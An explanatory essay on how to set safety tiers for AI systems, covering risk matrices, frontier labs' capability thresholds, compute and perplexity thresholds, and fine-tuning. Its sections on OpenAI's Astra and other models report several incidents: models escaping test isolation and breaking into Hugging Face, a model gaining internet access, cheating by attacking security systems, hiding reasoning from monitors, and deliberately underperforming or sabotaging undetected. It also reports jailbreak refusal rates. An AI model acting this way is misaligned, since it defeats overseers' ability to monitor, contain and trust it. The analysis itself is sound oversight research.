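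The technology class is useful because it separates a model's danger from the difficulty of checking it. The class can also change while the model stays the same. If researchers found a reliable way to verify hand detectors, a Class III detector could move to Class II, so an organisation should record when it chose the class and which methods it relied on. The boundary between Classes II and III is the weak point, because a manufacturer has a commercial reason to say that its methods are good enough. It would help if someone independent made that decision.

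A successor, ISO 22440, was still a draft in June 2026, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The draft includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which would matter to an engineer who uses a model to write control software. EASA's principle for such tools in aviation is that a tool may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, people who rely on the output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

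### Evidence for the model, the safeguards and the whole system

The Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems in any industry, but these are less helpful for choosing a tier. Safety Critical Systems Club (2020) did not distinguish systems by criticality. Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) added advice on adjusting the work to criticality and an illustrative two-level scheme, but said the objectives were not yet "proven through use".

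The main contribution of the SCSC's guidance is to divide the evidence between three parts of a system. In an application that diagnoses disease from medical images, these are the model that classifies an image, the surrounding checks that might reject a bad image or compare several classifiers, and the complete application with its patient records and scanner. Work on the model mainly prevents faults, and work on the checks makes the remaining faults less harmful. For the complete application, developers have to define what acceptably safe behaviour is.

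This helps a team decide what work a high tier should require. If blurred images cause most of the errors, a check that rejects them could help far more than another month of testing the classifier on sharp images. The SCSC also lets developers cover an objective only lightly if they justify it with a structured argument backed by evidence. This is more precise than giving the whole system a single label, but it gives reviewers more to check.

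### Three ways to combine factors

EASA's list of objectives works because an applicant can read it with two levels in mind. A company with hundreds of systems may still want to give each one a single tier. Suppose it scores authority and severity each from 1 to 4, and has two systems to classify.

The first system proposes a take-off speed, which the pilot checks and enters. It has little authority, but a wrong speed could cause a crash, so the company scores it 1 for authority and 4 for severity. The second steers the aircraft along the taxiway while a pilot watches and can brake. A mistake could injure people but is unlikely to destroy the aircraft, so the company scores it 3 for both authority and severity.

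One option is to take the highest factor. The speed assistant then gets a 4 and the taxiing system gets a 3, so the speed assistant needs more evidence.

Another method is to add the scores. The speed assistant gets 1 + 4 = 5 and the taxiing system gets 3 + 3 = 6, so the taxiing system now needs more assurance.

Or the company could decide on a tier for each combination and read the answer from a matrix, such as this invented one:

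| | Authority 1 | Authority 2 | Authority 3 | Authority 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Severity 2** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Severity 3** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Severity 4** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Both systems are now in tier 3. From the same scores, the first rule ranked the assistant higher, the second ranked the taxiing system higher, and the third tied them.

Setting the tier by the highest factor score prevents a low score on another factor from hiding a serious danger. But it also puts the speed assistant in the same tier as a system that sets the speed and takes off by itself. If many of a company's systems score 4 on at least one factor, the top tier fills up and no longer helps the company decide where to focus its effort.

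Adding uses both scores, but it lets a low one offset a high one and treats every step as equal. Aviation regulators allow a major failure on a large aircraft about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one about once in 10 million and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. Each step cuts the allowed rate by a factor of 100, while the corresponding scores of 2, 3 and 4 rise by only 1. Averaging, which the global bank used in its pilot, ranks systems in the same order as adding, but rounding the averages can erase differences between systems. The bank's formula would give the two aircraft systems 2.5 and 3, then round both to level 3.

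A matrix can treat each combination differently, as the IMDRF matrix does for medical software, and people can argue about one cell without changing the rest. But someone has to justify all 16 cells, and none of the three rules measures how often the pilot's check catches an error. Tier 3 may be enough for the assistant if pilots catch nearly every wrong speed, but its low authority score is misleading if they usually accept whatever appears on the screen.

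### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Many organisations use a different kind of matrix, which rates risks by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, examined these matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that they can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

A four-cell matrix is enough to show this. Probability and severity are each measured from 0 to 1, and any value above 0.5 is high. A hazard is rated low if both values are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are. Its quantitative risk is probability multiplied by severity.

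| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Quantitative risk | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09 | Medium |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14 | Low |

Hazard Q's risk is more than 50% greater than hazard P's, but the matrix rates it lower. Hazard P gets a medium rating because its probability is just over the threshold, however small the harm. This can happen because hazards with equal risk lie on a curve, since a lower probability can balance a greater severity, while the cells of a matrix have straight sides. Some cells will therefore contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours do.

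Matrices perform worse when likely harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare. In both hazards above, probability and severity add up to 0.75. Among all hazards with that sum, those rated low have risks above 0.125 and those rated medium have risks of 0.125 or less. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because the matrix ranks every pair of low-rated and medium-rated hazards in the wrong order, while a coin toss would sometimes be right.

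Cox also objects that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks can share a rating. Assessors may also disagree about severity when the outcome is uncertain. And a rating doesn't show how much it would cost to reduce the risk, so a company that treats the highest-rated risks first may spend its money badly.

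Cox's proof does not apply directly to a matrix of authority and severity, or to TR 5469. Multiplying "supervised by a pilot" by "major failure" doesn't give an amount of harm, so there is no true value to check a rating against. But if a company treats authority as a rough measure of the chance that nobody will catch a failure, the problem he identified does apply. His worst case may even be common, because a sensible airline gives the most freedom to the systems that can do the least damage.

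Cox's own work gives some support to those who defend matrices for screening, meaning a first sort before closer analysis. He showed that a carefully designed matrix can ensure that every risk in its top category is larger than every risk in its bottom one. Such a matrix needs a middle category to separate the two, and mistakes can happen when risks in the middle are compared with those in the other categories. The matrix could therefore identify the clearest cases at each end and leave the rest for closer analysis.

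Risk matrices also benefit from logarithmic scales, which E. S. Levine recommends in *Improving risk matrices* (2012). Each step on these scales multiplies the value by a fixed amount, such as ten, so lines of equal risk become straight diagonals. If each step is a factor of ten and the rating depends on the total number of steps along both scales, a smaller risk can still outrank a larger one, but only if the larger is less than ten times its size. Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015) also responds to the criticism with advice on better design.

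One practical argument for matrices is that a company choosing a tier often has no failure rate yet, as with the stroke program. Without a matrix, it may rely on an assessor's instinct, which is harder to inspect and can contain the same errors. This is a fair reason to use a matrix for initial sorting, provided that people can move a system to a higher tier when they learn more, but a weaker reason to use one to declare a system safe.

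The company with the two aircraft systems could keep its matrix and add a minimum of tier 4 for any system that could cause a catastrophe. The speed assistant would move up to tier 4, and the taxiing system would stay in tier 3.

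## Frontier AI developers: thresholds based on model capability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their safety requirements on what a model could do if misused or acting on its own. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models often can't base requirements on intended use, as regulators of medicines, devices and aircraft can, because most of a model's uses don't exist when it is finished. Each of the three companies has therefore defined capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and promises stronger safeguards or a fuller safety analysis if a model reaches one.

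The companies wrote these policies for catastrophes, not ordinary errors. A model can be far below every threshold and still draft terrible deviation assessments.

### From a threat to a safeguard

A threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. Suppose a developer worries about criminals who want to break into hospital computers but lack the skill to find new flaws in the software. The developer works out what a model would have to do to replace that missing skill, records this as the threshold, and tests whether its model can do it. If it can, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, blocking dangerous answers, restricting access and protecting the model against theft. Someone then has to decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

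Unlike the owner of the vial classifier, who wants to know how it behaves in normal use, a developer testing for a threshold wants to know the most its model can do, so it gives the model tools and many attempts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, found that the policies call for evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities. Companies typically run these evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards are inadequate.

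Weak tests can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some evaluations in the first year of its policy left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of greatly underestimating capabilities was low.

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing may only mean that the testers did a poor job. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it wrote one for Opus 4.6 without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to treat a doubtful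 case, and EASA similarly tells unsure applicants to assume the higher AI level.

### The wording that decides a case

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do, or how people must use it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Keep or improve its current protections, including filters on answers, access controls and security against theft |
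| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Apply protections at least that strong to a wider range of uses, and recommend policies to governments |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Have heavy reliance placed on it, wide access to sensitive assets, and enough capacity for independent action and deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage with irreversible global effects | Report on the model's abilities, its tendencies and how Anthropic monitors it |
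| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or contribute to a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, assess the model's behaviour and obtain outside review |

A "misaligned" model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The third threshold depends partly on use, and Anthropic labels the column "capability or usage threshold". A company could cross it by giving an existing model access to the systems that train its successors. Anthropic therefore adds action autonomy and consequence to a scheme that otherwise grades the model.

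The fourth threshold has been the hardest to write. Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. A doubled rate would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, not 18. Automated research must also plausibly have contributed a lot to the doubling, and the doubling must look likely to lead to even faster progress.

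Anthropic clarified this threshold in April 2026 and revised it in July. If AI tools doubled research productivity while a chip shortage halved the pace of progress, progress would look normal and the doubling test would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This fits the threshold's purpose, but whether the same model counts as having crossed it could depend on the supply of chips.

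OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

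A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. It can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. A model that broke into one well-defended program with an expert guiding it would not meet the first test, because that test requires success against many systems without human intervention.

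Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation, and it also discusses misalignment. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it would help attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's cyber threshold describes tasks, so OpenAI can test it largely in a laboratory. Google DeepMind's is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to check because the company also has to estimate how many attackers there are and how well their targets defend themselves.

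### From fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. In October 2024 the company applied the label to groups of safeguards instead of models. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they could miss new risks or trigger too early, and asked its staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. The first policy had set a sixfold safety margin between the models Anthropic tested and the danger point, but the company concluded that the science of evaluation could not support such a precise figure.

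Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. It still uses ASL labels for protections it already has, but no longer uses them to say what future models will need, because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control, and allows different ways of controlling it.

The argument is a safety case, or something close to one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. For the sabotage threshold, a developer might first argue that the model cannot do the damage because it fails at every long task it would need to complete unnoticed. Once the model gets better at such tasks, the developer would need a different argument, for example that the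 model cannot reach critical code, that monitors would catch it, or that it has no tendency to deceive people. Anthropic expects its own case to change in roughly this way.

Anthropic also cites competitors as a reason for the rewrite. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused and careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally.

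Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a model past the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic will match their protections before going ahead. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a related reservation, allowing the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

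Anthropic is right that total risk depends on every developer, but a tier is supposed to set a minimum, and outsiders can rely on that minimum much less if it falls when a competitor behaves badly. The maker of a stroke program could not ask the FDA for a lighter review because a rival was selling an untested one. Frontier developers can lower their requirements in response to a competitor mainly because they set the thresholds themselves.

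Someone must also judge whether a developer's arguments are adequate. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually make this judgment. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it.

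The main public evidence is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It describes the threats, test results and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Each report must cover released models and some internal ones, including any that Anthropic uses at large scale for fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

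The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can request a review in other cases. At least 200 employees see the full report, and the policy protects staff who report violations, which gives some people inside the company a chance to object, though they would be disputing their own employer's argument.

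### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

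By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and combined them into working attacks.

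This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, though it doesn't exactly match the wording of the threshold. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and OpenAI does not say how much the experts helped. The company may have more evidence than it published. If it did stretch the wording, it did so in the cautious direction, to its own considerable disadvantage. A company that wanted to release quickly could have used the same wording to argue for a High rating.

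Having classified the model, OpenAI had to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

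1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

The real figure could be much higher or lower. Attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers to block answers, applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts, and looks for abuse afterwards. It initially restricted Astra's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers. So the refusal rate alone can't show whether the release was safe, and OpenAI didn't publish a minimum acceptable rate.

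The company also tested how the models would behave without a malicious user. It gave them very hard or impossible hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The tests ran without the safeguards used in the company's products, so they provide information about the models themselves, though less if a model can tell it is being tested.

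Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was harder to monitor. Monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and Astra was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes complete sabotage tasks, without being detected.

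OpenAI points out that Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers asked it to, and that it broke safety rules less often than Sol in other tests. Both points count in Astra's favour, but the evasion still weakens the safety argument, because OpenAI relies on monitoring as one of its protections if Astra's training turns out to have failed. It also makes the test results less reliable, since a model that can hide deliberate failure could appear less capable than it is.

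Safeguards chosen for the model also affect uses unrelated to hacking. OpenAI warns that its monitors may pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. If a manufacturer built its deviation agent on Astra, an investigation could stop halfway with a batch still on hold. The manufacturer would need to test for this as well.

### A break-in during testing

In July 2026, before OpenAI classified Astra, some of its other models caused serious harm without being released. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability internally and had reduced their safeguards to measure everything they could do. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

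The model that did most of this was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI had rated Sol as High, not Critical. Under the April 2025 framework, the High level requires safeguards before deployment, and only the Critical level explicitly requires them during development regardless of release plans. If the research model was also below Critical, the framework's main safeguards would have applied only before a release, which OpenAI did not plan.

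OpenAI's later tests support this diagnosis. The company believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The evaluation had deliberately reduced those safeguards.

Extending safeguards to development at the Critical level does not fully solve the problem. A developer learns that a model is at that level by testing it, so the first dangerous test can happen before the stricter rules apply. Drawing out a model's full abilities also requires removing some of the safeguards that would normally contain them. The developer should therefore run the test under the controls for the highest level the model might plausibly reach. OpenAI moved in this direction in August, when it tightened controls on Astra before it was sure of the rating.

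Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have reported incidents during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. That increase looks proportionate for a model that can break into other companies' systems, but would be hard to justify for one that writes marketing copy.

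In the same August statement, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It restarted that run on 28 August. It also said it would change the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

### Safety cases before training, and safeguards for each stage

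OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out guidelines that apply much earlier than release. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to turn these practices into formal rules.

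*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), an article for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews a training run. The documentation should cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

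The guidelines also cover safety cases that become invalid. If a high-priority alert gets no response within a set time, training pauses automatically. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. This is a form of change control that responds to new knowledge about the system as well as to changes in it.

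The dissenting report is probably the best part of the arrangement. A company's safety case contains the evidence that supports its plan, and a colleague assigned to attack the plan has a reason to look for the evidence it leaves out. But whoever writes the dissent and the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, so the arrangement is weaker than the independent assessment that an EU notified body gives a medical device. 卜 recommends that auditors get enough access to check the case, which would help if the auditors come from outside the company.

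The guidelines came out during another pause. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts its teams should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was among the most serious, the teams missed that target by a wide margin.

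OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added two independent barriers against the same kind of failure. It has since built a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system would have saved little time in September unless someone had given the order sooner.

*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises how developers restart work after a pause. Its author searched the literature for a framework that says what must be true before a company resumes, and found no numbers or solid criteria. Companies promise to reduce risk to an "acceptable level", which the author considers circular. The exception is protection against model theft, for which the research organisation RAND has defined five security levels. The two new barriers were a definite repair, but a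 company that has not set restart conditions in advance can always decide that its repairs are enough.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company's safeguards now change as a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move. The table is based on the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
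|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees use it for real work | Trained behaviour, classifiers that block dangerous activity, and monitoring |
| Release | Outside people and organisations use it | Trained behaviour, classifiers, and investigation of suspicious users |

OpenAI relies on isolation in the first stage because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. A research model may not have finished its safety training. Researchers may also use it on a far larger scale than a customer would; OpenAI cites the 10,000 agents it put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, models take vast numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

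OpenAI says that risk changes greatly when it begins using a model internally, because the model can then access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before then, the company tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. A misaligned model might do more damage in internal use than in a customer's chat window, although many people would not count internal use as "deployment".

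With this arrangement, OpenAI bases safeguards on both a model's capability and its setting. This improves on a scheme tied to release and is closer to how the FDA and EASA work. The same model needs different protection in a sealed test environment than in an office where it can access the company's code.

### Should the tiers use numbers?

The terms "sufficiently minimize" and "strong argument" leave a lot to judgement, a criticism that *Bounding the Black Box* makes of risk-based rules in general. The alternative is to base the tier on a numerical estimate of risk.

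Suppose 200 criminal groups attack hospital networks in a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success does $50 million of damage on average. An unprotected model would raise the success rate to 3%. All these figures are invented. The risk that the model adds is

200 × (0.03 − 0.01) × $50 million = $200 million a year

Safeguards that prevented 90% of the extra successes would cut this to $20 million. A regulator could require an outside audit for any model that adds more than $10 million a year and forbid release above $100 million. The model could then be released only with the safeguards in place and after passing the audit.

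This has clear advantages over a capability threshold. It gives developers credit for safeguards that work, and it would show if two companies with similar models disagreed by a factor of ten about the danger. It also gives developers a point at which they can stop adding safeguards, which matters for proportionality. A company can't use a capability rating of "High" or "Critical" to decide whether another month of testing is worth the cost.

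The inputs to this calculation are weak. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 50 to 800, the added risk with safeguards is anywhere from $5 million to $80 million, so the developer can't tell whether it needs the audit. Attackers will also respond to the safeguards, unlike metal fatigue in a wing. And there is no record of past attempts at a biological weapon worse than any in history, so the estimate would rest largely on expert opinion, which the calculation can make look more solid than it is.

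A threshold can apply to either added risk or total risk. In the example, the hospitals faced $100 million a year of expected damage before the model existed. If ten companies each release a model that adds $9 million, none needs the audit, but together they may add up to $90 million. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to report the absolute risk from its models even when it thinks its own contribution is small. It has described the Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but its policy doesn't set a figure at which the risk would be too high.

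Numerical estimates seem worth publishing, with wide ranges, because a developer has to state what it believes about attackers and safeguards to produce them. They are not yet reliable enough to be used as an automatic rule for release decisions. A regulator that wants a number it can check today has to measure something simpler.

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

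Providers of these models must test them, including through deliberate attacks. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft. A later section discusses when a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take

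6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over. The two models would probably have similar abilities, which is a problem with any sharp boundary.

The main advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts. They can then find out which rules apply without building a dangerous model or running a risky test on one. The estimate also leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "many hardened systems".

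But training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. If better methods let developers reach the same ability with a third of the computation each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, and the presumption would miss it. Developers can also get more from a finished model, without adding to its training total, by giving it more time to think, better tools, or thousands of copies of itself to work with. An inefficient model, meanwhile, could use a lot of computation and be fairly harmless. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps, but only with models it has noticed.

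OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, including those under the AI Act, and uses the legal compute thresholds. The company's separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on compute and may define catastrophic risk differently. A single model can therefore trigger one set of duties because of its compute and another because of its capabilities.

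### Measuring ability directly

By December 2026, OpenAI was proposing that developers share thresholds for how far future systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), ai-today.org's AI-assisted summary of a post by the company and its leaders, reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI also decided to publish how its own models' perplexity had changed over time.

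Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave each token that actually came next a probability p, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If it raises the probability to 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2.

Perplexity has some advantages over both compute and ordinary tests. It falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method, so it would reflect progress that a compute threshold misses. It also remains informative after a model gets every question right on a test, as Astra did on the public hacking benchmark. Measuring it can take few resources and doesn't require letting a model attack anything.

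Perplexity is a poor guide to any particular danger. A model might predict novels and news reports better than its predecessor without getting better at finding software flaws. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's ability to complete long tasks while leaving its perplexity on ordinary text unchanged or even making it worse. Companies would also have to agree on a secret test text, because a model trained on the text would score too well, and on a common unit, because models divide text into tokens differently. Testers could use perplexity to help decide when a model deserves a closer look, but they would still have to find out what the model can do.

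OpenAI wants the first shared safety check to look at how well people can monitor a model. According to ai-today.org, the proposal leaves open the exact threshold and how a developer would pass the check. Astra would be an awkward first case because it was harder to monitor than Sol but behaved better in most tests. Developers would have to agree how much added difficulty in monitoring they would accept in return for better behavior.

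## Fine-tuned and reconfigured models: how much earlier evidence still applies

A developer tests the model it releases, but a company that deploys the model usually changes something first. It may write its own instructions, connect the model to its documents or train it further. Whether the developer's results still apply depends on what the company changed and what each test measured.

### What each kind of change can alter

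In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) distinguish changes to a model's parameters from changes that leave them alone, such as new prompts, new tools and different ways of choosing the output. Changes to the parameters include fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores them less precisely to save memory.

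The table applies this to the assistant that drafts deviation assessments.

| Change | Example | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Make the choice of words more random | How much answers vary, and sometimes their accuracy |
| System prompt (standing instructions added to every request) | "Keep assessments under 150 words" | The content and length of every draft, including what it leaves out |
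| Retrieval source (documents the system looks up and adds to the request) | Switch to the new edition of the company's procedures | The facts behind a draft |
| Connected tool | Let the assistant query the cold store's temperature log | What information it can reach and, if the tool can change records, what damage it can do |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on past assessments | Potentially any behaviour, even on subjects absent from the training data |

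The rows run from the shallowest change to the deepest, but a deeper change is not necessarily more dangerous. Adding a tool that can release a batch could do more harm than a fine-tune that only affects writing style.

If the parameters stay the same, the developer's account of the training data remains true, and the model still has any ability the developer found in it. But the developer did not test the model with the company's instructions and documents, so its test results can't show how the whole system will behave.

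### Why a small change can have distant effects

A programmer who changes how a laboratory system rounds temperatures can search the code for every report that uses the rounding function and retest those reports. This method sometimes misses effects, but it is why a company that changes one setting in a GAMP Category 4 product can often limit retesting to the functions that setting controls.

A language model has no equivalent list. Many of the same parameters contribute to answers about vials, tax and poetry, and the system prompt can affect every word. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on the training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with those on the broader evaluation questions.

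Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for predicting how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. A manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can therefore commit to tests and pass marks, but it can't promise how retraining will change the model's behaviour.

The software around the model is easier to verify. If a company changes only the prompt, an engineer can still show that the login page and the audit log work as before.

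### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a company could accidentally make a model less safe by fine-tuning it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama-2 model on popular public datasets of harmless requests and helpful answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the suppliers prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

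After one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst score on 31.8% of the requests. The unmodified model got that score on 1.8% in another experiment. The comparison is only approximate because that experiment used a different system prompt, which affects the score by itself.

Safety fell most consistently for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data cut the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%.

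These models are now old, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. The practical advice from Qi and colleagues is still sound: a company that fine-tunes a model for a school tutoring app should invest in its own safety measures and not rely on the original model's.

### Emergent misalignment

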